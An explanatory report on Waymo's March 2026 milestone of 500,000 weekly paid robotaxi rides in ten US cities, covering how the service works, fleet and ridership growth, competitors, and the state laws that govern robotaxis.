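# Waymo's 500,000 weekly paid robotaxi rides across ten US cities

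## What did Waymo announce in March 2026, and how does the service work?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver aboard. In the last week of March 2026, it posted on X that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week. It was then carrying passengers in ten US cities. Levin, in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, noted that the rate had doubled since April 2025. Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, compared it with 50,000 a week in May 2024 and calculated that half a million rides a week is about 50 a minute.

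A paid ride is one completed trip that a customer pays for, however many people are in the car. The count excludes driving with nobody aboard and free trips, such as those Waymo gives its employees while it tests a new city. Waymo counts metropolitan areas as cities, and it often serves only part of one. When Waymo (2026) admitted its first riders in Miami, the service area (the mapped zone within which a customer can start and end a ride) covered 60 square miles.

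Waymo published the 500,000 figure itself, and no auditor has verified it. Levin and Oh both took it from Waymo, without a breakdown by city. The round number could describe a typical week or an unusually good one. Public filings can be used to check parts of it, but they don't provide a national count of rides. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose permit a company needs to charge robotaxi passengers in that state, collects quarterly trip reports that cover two of the ten cities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that investigates vehicle defects, gets a count of the affected cars each time Waymo files a recall. A recall is a formal remedy for a safety defect, and for Waymo it is usually a software update.

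Waymo began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car project. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 mph. Waymo (2020) describes this as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. The project became a separate Alphabet company, named Waymo, in December 2016. The next year it started carrying invited riders around Phoenix in Chrysler minivans, with a safety driver at the wheel. In the summer of 2019 it removed the safety drivers for a few hundred of those riders, all of whom had agreed not to discuss the rides publicly, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix.

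### The ten cities

Sources disagree about when Waymo "launched" in a given city, mostly because the company opens in stages. San Francisco has at least four possible launch dates. When Waymo published *To our fellow San Franciscans* (2022), volunteers in its "Trusted Tester" program had been riding for six months. Members of the public began taking driverless rides in late 2022, and Waymo won the CPUC permit that let it charge them in August 2023 (Waymo, 2023). It still admitted people gradually from a waitlist until June 25, 2024, when San Francisco became the second US city, after Phoenix, where anyone could hail a robotaxi (Axios, *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco*, 2024).

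Los Angeles followed the same course more quickly. On March 14, 2024, Waymo started a standing service there for selected members of the public, after giving over 15,000 driverless rides in a traveling demonstration that began in October 2023 (Waymo, 2024). Rides on the new service were free for the first few weeks. *Waymo's robotaxis now open to anyone who wants a driverless ride* (Liedtke, 2024) dates the opening to everyone to November 12, 2024.

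In the table, "first public rides" means the start of an ongoing driverless service for at least some members of the public, whether or not they paid at first.

| City | First public rides | Access in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 8, 2020 | Open to everyone |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Late 2022 (paid from August 2023) | Open to everyone |
| Los Angeles | March 14, 2024 (paid some weeks later) | Open to everyone |
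| Austin | March 4, 2025 | Open to everyone, through Uber |
| Atlanta | June 24, 2025 | Open to everyone, through Uber |
| Miami | January 22, 2026 | By invitation (open to all from April 15) |
| Orlando | February 24, 2026 | By invitation (open to all from April 15) |
| Dallas | February 24, 2026 | By invitation (open to all from August 4) |
| Houston | February 24, 2026 | By invitation (open to all from August 20) |
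| San Antonio | February 24, 2026 | By invitation (open to all from October 14) |

When Waymo made the announcement, anyone with a phone could hail a ride in five of the ten cities, while in the other five the company chose who could ride. CBS News' *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida* (2026) described a Miami waitlist of 10,000 people. Service began in the last four cities on the same day, a month before the announcement, when Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported the move into Texas and Florida. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) promised invitations "on a rolling basis" to people who had downloaded the app.

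Invitation-only service sometimes carried many riders. *Florida's New Way to Ride* (Waymo, 2026) reports that Waymo had already carried more than 150,000 people from its invitation lists in Miami and Orlando. Waymo reported in August that it had carried nearly as many in Dallas before that city opened fully. But those totals built up over months. In February, before the last four cities opened, Waymo was already giving more than 400,000 rides a week in the other six (Waymo, 2026). Most of the 500,000 weekly rides almost certainly came from those older markets, so the business was less evenly spread than the phrase "ten cities" suggests.

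### One ride, from booking to drop-off

In most cities, customers book a ride in Waymo's own app, where they enter a destination, see a price and confirm. In 2024 Axios described the fare as a base fee plus charges for time and distance, much like Uber's or Lyft's.

In Austin and Atlanta, customers book through Uber instead. Uber may offer a Waymo car at no extra cost to a customer who orders an ordinary ride such as an UberX, and the customer can accept it or switch to a car with a human driver. Uber (2025) explained this arrangement at the Austin launch, and Maredia (2025), in *Atlanta*, described the same one for that city.

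In March 2026, the car sent to a customer was a white electric Jaguar with a dome on its roof. The dome displays the customer's initials to distinguish the car from identical ones waiting nearby. The customer unlocks the doors from the app, takes any seat except the driver's, and presses a button to start. Staff can use cabin cameras to check that the car is clean, look for lost property and see whether passengers are following the rules. Waymo says the microphones stay off except during calls to rider support.

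From here the driving system, which Waymo calls the Waymo Driver, takes over. It consists of the sensors, computers and software that drive the car. It uses three kinds of sensor, and the 2015 prototype carried earlier versions of all three.

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times how long each one takes to bounce back. The car's long-range lidar reaches roughly 300 meters, a distance light travels and returns in two millionths of a second. The computer combines many of these timings into a three-dimensional cloud of points that shows the shape and distance of the things around the car, by day or night. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it works better in rain and fog, and it measures speed directly because the frequency of the echo shifts when an object moves toward the car or away from it. Cameras supply the color and fine detail that the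 other two lack, including whether a traffic light is red or green.

The car also carries a map that Waymo prepared in advance. It is much more detailed than a phone map and shows the position of individual lanes, curbs, crosswalks and traffic signals. The software matches the lidar's points against the map to locate the car more precisely than satellite positioning alone would allow, particularly between tall buildings. The map also records what is normally there, so the software can focus more on unexpected objects, such as a van parked across the lane, than on a curb in its usual place.

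After locating nearby road users, the software estimates what each one is likely to do over the next few seconds. A pedestrian standing at the curb with one foot in the road may wait or cross, so the software has to allow for both. It then compares possible paths for the car and picks one that keeps a safe distance, obeys the traffic rules and makes progress toward the destination. It repeats this cycle many times a second, so the chosen path can change as soon as the pedestrian steps out.

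Errors can enter at any of these stages. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software had concluded that they were in the bus's way, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its sensors detected the water, but the car slowed down and kept going, so the fault lay in how it chose to respond. Waymo first responded by altering the maps and adding weather restrictions that kept cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

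Sometimes the software cannot choose a path with enough confidence, for example when a road crew's cones could mean that either of two lanes is closed. The car can then send a request to remote assistance staff, who look at the camera views and answer a question or suggest a path, but do not steer. Waymo has maintained since *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) that no human driver controls the car, either from inside it or remotely, and that the driving system can reject a suggestion. If advice is not enough, roadside assistance workers travel to the car and move or recover it. Passengers who need help can talk to rider support, a separate service, through the app or the screens in the car.

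The car looks for a legal place to stop near the destination, so the passenger may have a short walk. Passengers can press a "pull over" button to get out sooner. After the passenger gets out, the car drives empty to its next customer or to a depot to charge.

Waymo includes those empty miles in its statistics. It reports rider-only miles, meaning miles driven without a human driver or safety operator in the car, whether or not there is a passenger. The total includes trips to pickups and chargers. In March 2026 Waymo's cars were covering about four million rider-only miles a week, or about eight for every paid ride. Because some of those miles were empty, the average passenger's journey must have been shorter than eight miles.

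### How many cars

News reports often pair the 500,000 rides with a fleet of "about 3,000" cars. Oh did too, though she dated the fleet figure to December 2025. The exact number, 3,067, comes from the school-bus recall that Waymo filed on December 10, 2025. It covers cars that could operate without a driver, used the fifth-generation driving system (the version in the Jaguars), and had run the faulty software. Waymo released that software on August 20 and began replacing it on November 5, so the number describes the fleet of that autumn. NHTSA still used 3,067 as its fleet estimate when it opened an investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school.

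By spring the fleet was much larger. The count closest in date to the announcement comes from the flooding recall, which covered 3,791 cars as of April 20, 2026. Another filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), listed 3,871 fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel as of May 19.

Dividing 500,000 weekly rides by 3,067 cars gives about 23 rides per car per day, while using the April count of 3,791 gives about 19. Cars in regular service probably averaged somewhat more than 19, because the April count includes every car able to run without a driver, even any under repair or being tested in cities not yet open. It also includes some sixth-generation vehicles, and Waymo did not welcome its first riders in the Ojai, the van that carries that system, until May 28. About 20 rides a day is less than one an hour for a car that can work around the clock, so the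 company's figure of 500,000 is plausible, though this calculation doesn't confirm it.

Waymo has since added both cars and cities. Nashville joined the service in April 2026, and Waymo counted 14 cities once Denver, San Diego and Tampa had their first public riders. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had 4,488 driverless cars in November, when it recalled them all.

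## How did weekly rides grow from 50,000 to 500,000?

Waymo or its parent, Alphabet, announces round ride counts after passing them rather than on a schedule, so the public record of its growth rests on about seven dates. In early 2023 Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Human Progress' *Waymo has doubled its weekly robotaxi rides in less than a year*. By May 2024 the figure was 50,000. *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) reported 100,000 on August 20, 2024. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, announced 200,000 in February 2025, and CNBC's *Waymo reports 250,000 paid robotaxi rides per week in U.S* (2025) reported 250,000 on April 24. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reported "more than 400,000" in February 2026. The 500,000 announcement came less than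 two months later.

### A slower rate, but more rides

Weekly rides grew tenfold in about 22 months, doubling roughly every 6.7 months on average, though the actual pace varied a great deal.

| Period | Weekly paid rides | Average growth per month | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to May 2024 | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 11% | About 3,000 |
| May to August 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | About 23% | About 15,000 |
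| August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | About 12% | About 18,000 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | About 6.5% | About 23,000 |

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in 22 months, and the growth was closer to linear than exponential. Waymo went from 50,000 weekly rides in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, then added another 250,000 over the next 11 months. Although it added slightly more rides in the second period, percentage growth slowed sharply after the summer of 2024. Doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 took a little over three months, while doubling from 250,000 to 500,000 took 11.

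These rates are approximate, because Waymo announces a milestone some time after reaching it and usually says "more than". The February 2026 figure of "more than 400,000" may have been well below the actual count, since Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, puts it at 450,000 by December 2025. If that is right, there was no sudden surge in the spring, even though the announced figures imply that Waymo added 100,000 weekly rides in under two months, several times its usual pace.

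### The claim that trips quadrupled

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said that the company's trips quadrupled in 2025. In a February post, Waymo wrote that annual volume had "more than tripled" to 15 million rides. Contrary Research counts 4 million trips in 2024, which makes the 2025 total 3.75 times as large. Mawakana's figure is a fair rounding if she meant yearly totals.

Waymo's weekly rides a little more than doubled during 2025, from about 200,000 early in the year to 450,000 in December, by Sacra's figures. Its yearly total grew more, nearly fourfold from 2024 to 2025, because a yearly total reflects the average level across the year. Waymo averaged about 77,000 rides a week in 2024, when it spent more than half the year below 100,000, and about 290,000 a week in 2025. Much of the climb between those averages took place in late 2024.

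In the same February post, Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, the venture capital firm that helped lead Waymo's latest investment round, said instead that Waymo had tripled its weekly paid rides in a year. The milestones don't support that. Even if the February 2026 figure was really 450,000, it was 2.25 times the figure a year earlier.

Waymo's monthly trips in California also grew, from 541,378 in December 2024 to 1,257,187 in December 2025, or 2.3 times as many. These figures come from Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the monthly totals Waymo must file with the CPUC. The filings are the best available check on Waymo's announcements, but Waymo supplies those numbers too. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* notes that Waymo had to correct its 2022 reports after leaving out some rides by guests of its employees. The agency also redacts fields that Waymo claims are confidential,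 including most details of where trips begin and end.

### More cars or busier cars

Waymo can give more rides by running more cars or by getting more rides out of each one. When Waymo announced 100,000 weekly rides in August 2024, CleanTechnica put the robotaxi fleet at more than 700 vehicles. That comes to about 20 rides per car per day.

The figure for March 2026 is similar, at about 19 using the April fleet count and at most 23 using the older count of 3,067 cars.

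The dates can also be matched more closely, with some guesswork about California's share of rides. In October 2025, when the count of 3,067 cars was current, Waymo was giving about 275,000 rides a week in California. At the milestones just before and after that month, California supplied between 62% and 72% of all rides. If its October share was in the same range, Waymo was giving between 380,000 and 445,000 rides a week nationally, or 18 to 21 per car per day.

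From August 2024 to March 2026, weekly rides grew fivefold and the fleet grew slightly more than fivefold, so nearly all of the growth in rides came with more cars.

Before August 2024, busier cars seem to have mattered more. Platform Aeronaut found at least 320 different vehicles in the California filings for March through May 2024, which means each averaged no more than about 11 trips a day. August's figure of 20 is only roughly comparable, because it includes Phoenix and some of the 320 cars probably joined partway through the spring. But a large rise in rides per car would help explain Waymo's fastest doubling, which took a single summer.

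The number of vehicles listed in Waymo's recall filings rose 26% between the fall of 2025 and May 2026. California trips rose 20% between October and April, so the fleet was growing at least as fast as ridership there. Some press coverage of the 500,000 milestone said the fleet had stayed flat while rides rose, probably because it repeated a fleet number that was several months old. By May, Newswav's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* had mentioned the newer count of 3,800 recalled vehicles.

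Although each car held steady at 20 rides a day, the average ride in California lengthened from 2.9 miles in August 2024 to 3.9 miles in March 2026. Over the same period, the average wait between passengers fell from about 32 minutes to 18. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, an MIT study of the state's filings from August 2023 through December 2025, Abdelhalim found a similar drop. He suggests that a larger fleet and more customers let Waymo spread its cars more evenly across the service area, so idle cars were closer to their next passengers. Waymo appears to have used the time saved for longer rides rather than more rides per car.

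In February, Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion, partly to add cars to its fleet, in an investment round that valued the company at $126 billion.

### Where the customers came from

Waymo found riders for those cars by ending its waitlists, enlarging its service areas, adding freeway and airport trips, and entering new cities. These changes depended on each other, because new riders needed both access to the app and cars nearby. The 450,000 extra weekly rides therefore can't be divided among them, but the monthly filings give some idea of which changes coincided with faster growth.

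Ending the waitlists seems to have mattered most in 2024. Abdelhalim calculates that California trips grew by an average of 15% a month over the period he studied, and by as much as 50% a month in mid-2024. He links that peak to the expansion into Los Angeles and the end of San Francisco's waitlist. But the timing makes Los Angeles the more likely cause of the biggest jump. Average daily trips rose by half in May 2024, soon after Waymo began charging for rides there and a month before San Francisco opened to everyone. They rose by more than a quarter in July, the first full month of open access in San Francisco.

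Opening Los Angeles to everyone in November 2024 had less visible effect. Daily trips in California rose about 15% that month and 4% the next. In August 2024, Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, had told Mathews that more than 150,000 people were on the Los Angeles waitlist. With so many people waiting, the number of cars probably limited rides more than the number of customers did.

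Waymo's strongest quarter of 2025 came without a larger service area. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that ride requests in California rose 40% between the third and fourth quarters, while the number of census tracts (small areas used for population statistics, typically home to about 4,000 people) in Waymo's filings stayed at 1,796. Some of that increase was a recovery from June 2025, when Waymo suspended service in Los Angeles during civil unrest and the state's trips fell by a third. But daily trips in October were still 39% above their level in May, before the suspension.

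The evidence that freeway access increased ridership is more mixed. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, which made longer journeys practical, and Abdelhalim names freeways and suburban expansion as likely reasons why rides grew longer. But the average ride had been getting longer throughout 2025, without a sharp jump in November, and California's daily trips rose less than 4% between November and March. Winter may have reduced demand. Still, freeway access did not produce growth close to that of mid-2024, and Waymo suspended it in May 2026. The effect of airport trips is harder to judge because the public filings don't separate them from other rides.

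### California's share and the newest cities

Levin wrote that expanding into new territory had helped Waymo reach 500,000 weekly rides, and pointed to Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which had opened the month before. California's filings can show how much those four cities could have added. The table compares each national milestone with Waymo's average weekly trips in California for the same month.

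| Month | National figure | California trips per week | California's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 32,000 | 65% |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 71,000 | 71% |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 140,000 | 70% |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 181,000 | 72% |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | 305,000 | At most 76% |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 308,000 | 62% |

The state's figures include unpaid trips, so they don't exactly match Waymo's count of paid rides. Robotaxi Tracker finds that 95.5% of California trips were paid in late 2025. Applying that rate to March lowers California's share from 62% to about 59%. On either count, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles accounted for around three-fifths of both Waymo's rides and the increase since May 2024.

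California trips barely changed between February and March 2026. If the national figures of 400,000 and 500,000 weekly rides were both exact, rides in the other eight cities would have had to double in less than two months, from about 95,000 a week to about 192,000. Sacra's estimate of 450,000 for December makes more sense because California's share that month would be 63%, nearly the same as in March, and the other cities' growth would be believable.

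In March, cities outside California accounted for roughly 190,000 rides a week, most of which must have come from Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists the size of each city's fleet as of September 2026, crediting Bloomberg and Waymo for the figures. Phoenix had more than 500 cars, Austin more than 300, and Atlanta and Miami more than 200 each. Dallas had 100, Houston and Orlando a little over 50 each, and San Antonio only "dozens".

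Most of the growth up to March 2026 came from serving more people in places where Waymo was already established. The four newest cities together had perhaps 250 cars in September. Even if they had had that many in March, at 20 rides per car per day they would have supplied 35,000 rides a week, or 7% of the total. Their actual contribution was almost certainly smaller, because Waymo had been carrying passengers there for only a month and was still choosing who could ride.

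Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's California trips reached a record 330,400 a week in April 2026. That is about two-thirds of the 500,000 weekly rides Waymo had announced in March. California trips then declined until late summer and set another record in September.

### Waymo beside Uber and other robotaxi companies

Half a million rides a week is still very small for a ride-hail service. Uber reported about 3.5 billion trips worldwide, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week. Waymo's March figure is about 0.2% of that.

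Waymo is far ahead of other American robotaxi companies. Mathews recounts that General Motors' Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, took its cars off the streets in late 2023 after its handling of an accident there. Amazon's Zoox is still at an early stage in California, where Platform Aeronaut lists 13,386 Zoox trips in June 2026, about 1% of Waymo's total for that month. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* reports that Zoox's San Francisco rides were free and that its first paid rides began in Las Vegas in August 2026.

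Tesla is harder to compare because it doesn't file robotaxi trip reports in California, where its Bay Area cars have a safety driver and run under the kind of permit a limousine company uses. It has been expanding quickly elsewhere, and by November 2026 it was operating without a supervisor in the car in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. On November 10 it passed Waymo in the number of driverless vehicles authorized in Texas, with 1,302 to Waymo's 1,297, and by December 4 it had 1,958. But an authorized car may not be carrying passengers, and total mileage suggests that Tesla's service has been much smaller. By October 2026 its robotaxis had driven a total of about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor, less than Waymo's cars were driving in a single week in March.

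Waymo's closest competitor in size is Apollo Go, which the Chinese technology company Baidu runs in Wuhan, Beijing and other cities, including Dubai since April 2026. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, when Waymo was giving about 275,000 in California alone.

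## Which laws let Waymo operate in these ten cities?

The United States has no national license for robotaxi services, so Waymo enters each market under state law. The ten cities it served in March 2026 are in five states: Arizona (Phoenix), California (the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles), Texas (Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio), Georgia (Atlanta) and Florida (Miami and Orlando). California is by far the strictest. Regulators there reviewed Waymo's plans before it could charge passengers, and they review them again whenever it wants to cover a new area. The other four states let a company start once it met conditions set by law, and largely accepted the company's own statement that it had met them. Most of the five states also have some form of preemption, meaning they stop cities from making their own rules for driverless cars.

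### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

Federal law governs how companies build vehicles. NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance without needing the agency's approval before a model goes on sale. After that, NHTSA investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. States govern how people use vehicles by licensing drivers, registering cars, writing traffic laws, setting insurance minimums and deciding who may carry passengers for money.

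The division between federal regulation of vehicles and state regulation of drivers assumed that the driver was human. Waymo's software is both part of the car and its driver, so NHTSA can treat a fault in it as a defect, and a state can decide whether to allow it on the road. No federal standard yet covers how a driverless car should behave at a crosswalk or near a school bus. Waymo needed no federal exemption to use its Jaguars because they kept their steering wheels and pedals and so already met the standards for ordinary cars.

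### California's two permits

In California, a company must first get the DMV's permission to run driverless cars on public roads, then the California Public Utilities Commission's permission to charge passengers.

A DMV deployment permit covers the places, types of road, speeds, weather and hours in which the company has designed its cars to drive. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Under the state's current rules, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must apply again before it adds an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. The DMV approves an application if the evidence satisfies it that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury.

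The DMV adopted those rules on April 28, 2026, a month after Waymo's announcement. New applicants must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. A company that already has a permit and wants to expand must drive 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. Waymo got its permits for San Francisco and Los Angeles under the older, looser rules.

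The older rules already let the DMV suspend a permit. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits because it said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The new rules also allow milder measures, so the DMV can now cut the number of cars, shrink the area, limit hours, roads or weather, or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard". In November 2026 it issued an order to Waymo over freeway driving.

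The DMV can also immediately suspend any car under an open federal recall of its driving system. This power is broad in principle, because Waymo's recalls sometimes cover its whole driverless fleet. A company can contest an immediate suspension at a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime.

Companies must send the California DMV copies of the crash reports they file with NHTSA, along with quarterly reports on miles driven and on cars that became immobilized. California will keep requiring the crash reports even if NHTSA drops its own reporting order. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The rule sets no fine for the notice, so any consequences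 depend on how the DMV responds.

To get a passenger service permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), a company must hold the DMV permit, carry insurance and write a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain how riders will identify the right car, reach a person during the trip and get help if someone threatens them, and it must work for passengers with disabilities. *Resolution TL-19144*, which gave Waymo its first CPUC permit, states that the commission "may modify, suspend, or revoke" a permit. The commissioners voted on that application, but staff can approve later expansions if the revised plan meets the existing rules.

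California has approved four Waymo applications in this way. The dates come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| What Waymo asked for | Filed with the CPUC | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Part of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
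| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai van | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The most recent approval is by far the largest. It covers 18 counties from Sonoma to San Diego, including all of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and two new markets, Sacramento and San Diego (Electrek, *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties*, 2026). In *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts twelve of the counties as new to Waymo. The institute thought the commission had moved fairly quickly for a state agency, though it took about four times as long as it had on the two previous expansions.

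Safety questions caused part of the delay. On May 1 the commission's staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during large-scale service failures. Waymo described its age checks, in-car detection of minors and incident teams, and the staff accepted the answers. The approval took effect the same day, although Waymo said it would expand gradually.

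### Texas before and after SB 2807

Texas did not require a permit for driverless cars when Waymo began carrying passengers there. Its 2017 law let anyone run a car without a driver if the car could obey traffic laws, met federal standards, had a recording device, and was registered and insured. The law also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules.

In 2025 the Texas Legislature revised this with *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires any company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver to hold an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The company must state that its cars meet the old conditions and a new one, that they can stop safely on their own if the driving system fails. It must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for how police, firefighters and ambulance crews can reach the company's staff and move the car. Operating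 without authorization is a crime, and each day counts as a separate offense.

The Texas Senate passed the final bill by 30 votes to 1 and the House by 96 to 42. The House vote fell just short of the two-thirds of all members needed for a Texas law to take effect immediately, so the law took effect on September 1, 2025. But companies had until May 28, 2026, 90 days after the state's detailed rules came into force, to comply, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Waymo therefore still needed no authorization for driverless service in Texas when it opened in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in February 2026, or when it announced 500,000 weekly rides a month later.

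The department must approve any complete application for the new authorization. It charges no fee, and the authorization never expires. Unlike California's DMV, the department does not evaluate a safety case, so the state relies on the company's statement until something goes wrong.

Suspending an authorization takes longer than in California. The department must first determine that a car is unsafe and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It then sends the company a notice with its evidence and a deadline for fixing the problem. If the company certifies a fix in time, the matter normally ends there. Otherwise the department issues a decision. The company can ask the department to review that decision, and can then take it to a separate state hearings office. If that office doesn't hold a hearing within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization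 back. The department has said it is unlikely to act on complaints that don't meet the serious-injury standard, and a complaint about a robotaxi that only held up traffic probably wouldn't.

The law did give the public better information. In 2025, Austin's transportation staff had to ask the companies how many cars they were running. Waymo said "100+" and Tesla said about 20, though neither had a legal duty to share its figure, according to Austin Monitor. On the day the rules became enforceable, anyone could look up the statewide numbers. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that Waymo had registered 577 vehicles and Tesla 42.

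The 2025 law still bars cities from regulating driverless cars. It lets state agencies regulate them, which the old law banned, as long as the agencies don't discriminate against driverless cars. Local police can still enforce traffic law, and they issue any ticket to the company that holds the authorization.

### Arizona, Georgia and Florida

Governor Doug Ducey opened Arizona's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in 2015, and his second order, in March 2018, set terms for cars with nobody inside. Waymo began its public driverless service in Phoenix in October 2020, and the legislature passed a full statute, House Bill 2813, in 2021. A company must give the state a plan for how police should deal with its cars and a written statement that the cars comply with federal standards, can obey traffic laws and can reach a safe stop if the system fails. To carry paying passengers, Waymo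 obtained the kind of state permit that Uber and Lyft hold.

Arizona has also halted a company's testing quickly. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later.

Georgia's Senate Bill 219 of 2017 lets a driverless car operate without a licensed driver. The car must be able to obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure, and its owner must insure it and register it as fully autonomous. Georgia does not require a deployment permit like California's. Uber, which takes Waymo's bookings in Atlanta, already had permission to arrange rides.

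Florida's House Bill 311, passed in 2019, removed the last requirement for a licensed person to be ready to take over driving. A robotaxi service must carry at least $1 million of liability coverage for each car while it is in service. The law also bars local governments from imposing taxes, fees or other requirements on driverless cars, although airports and seaports may charge them the same sort of fees they charge similar services.

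| State | Permit needed | Regular data required | Power to suspend | What cities can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV permit for the cars, CPUC permit to charge passengers | Crashes, miles and immobilized cars to the DMV; trips to the CPUC | Both agencies; the DMV can act immediately | Clear cars from emergency zones; no veto over service |
| Texas | State authorization, enforceable since May 28, 2026 | List of vehicles and updates to the company's statements | State motor vehicle department, after notice and time to fix the problem | Enforce traffic law; no rules of their own |
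| Arizona | Written statement and police plan; ride-hail permit | No routine trip or mileage reports | State can withdraw the ride-hail permit | No city permit needed to start |
| Georgia | No driverless permit; special registration | No routine trip or mileage reports | No driverless permit to suspend | No city permit needed to start |
| Florida | No driverless permit; insurance and safety conditions | No routine trip or mileage reports | No driverless permit to suspend | No local taxes, fees or rules, except airport and seaport fees |

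In all five states, companies must report serious crashes to NHTSA. But only California collects enough data to show how many rides Waymo gives and how far its cars travel empty. Outside California, researchers and city officials know little about Waymo's service beyond what the company chooses to publish.

### Places that held back

Waymo has had much more trouble in places where the law is still written for human drivers. Mawakana said in February 2026 that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no robotaxi rules (Claims Journal, 2026).

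New York is the largest market that has stayed closed to driverless taxis. Testing there requires a state permit and a city permit that costs $5,000 a year, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. In August 2025, Waymo got permission to test eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn with a trained specialist at the wheel. It couldn't carry passengers without a driver because state law had no provision for that.

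In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in her budget letting companies apply to run driverless services in New York State outside New York City. Early the next month, Mawakana was still describing the rest of the state as an opportunity. Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19. Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) quotes her spokesperson as saying that "the support was not there to advance this proposal". Lawmakers and labor groups had objected, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (2026) estimates that Waymo had spent about $1.8 million since 2019 on lobbying Hochul and the legislature. Waymo told Bloomberg that it was "disappointed" and would keep working with lawmakers, according to Transport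 Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026).

The testing ended six weeks later. The city had already extended Waymo's permission once, to March 31, which left the next decision to the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani. City & State (2025) noted that he had once joined taxi drivers on a hunger strike and that they had backed his campaign. THE CITY's *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026) reported that the city's transportation department confirmed in April that the permits had expired. The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo* went further, reporting that Mamdani had declined to renew them, and the Transport Workers Union praised him for it.

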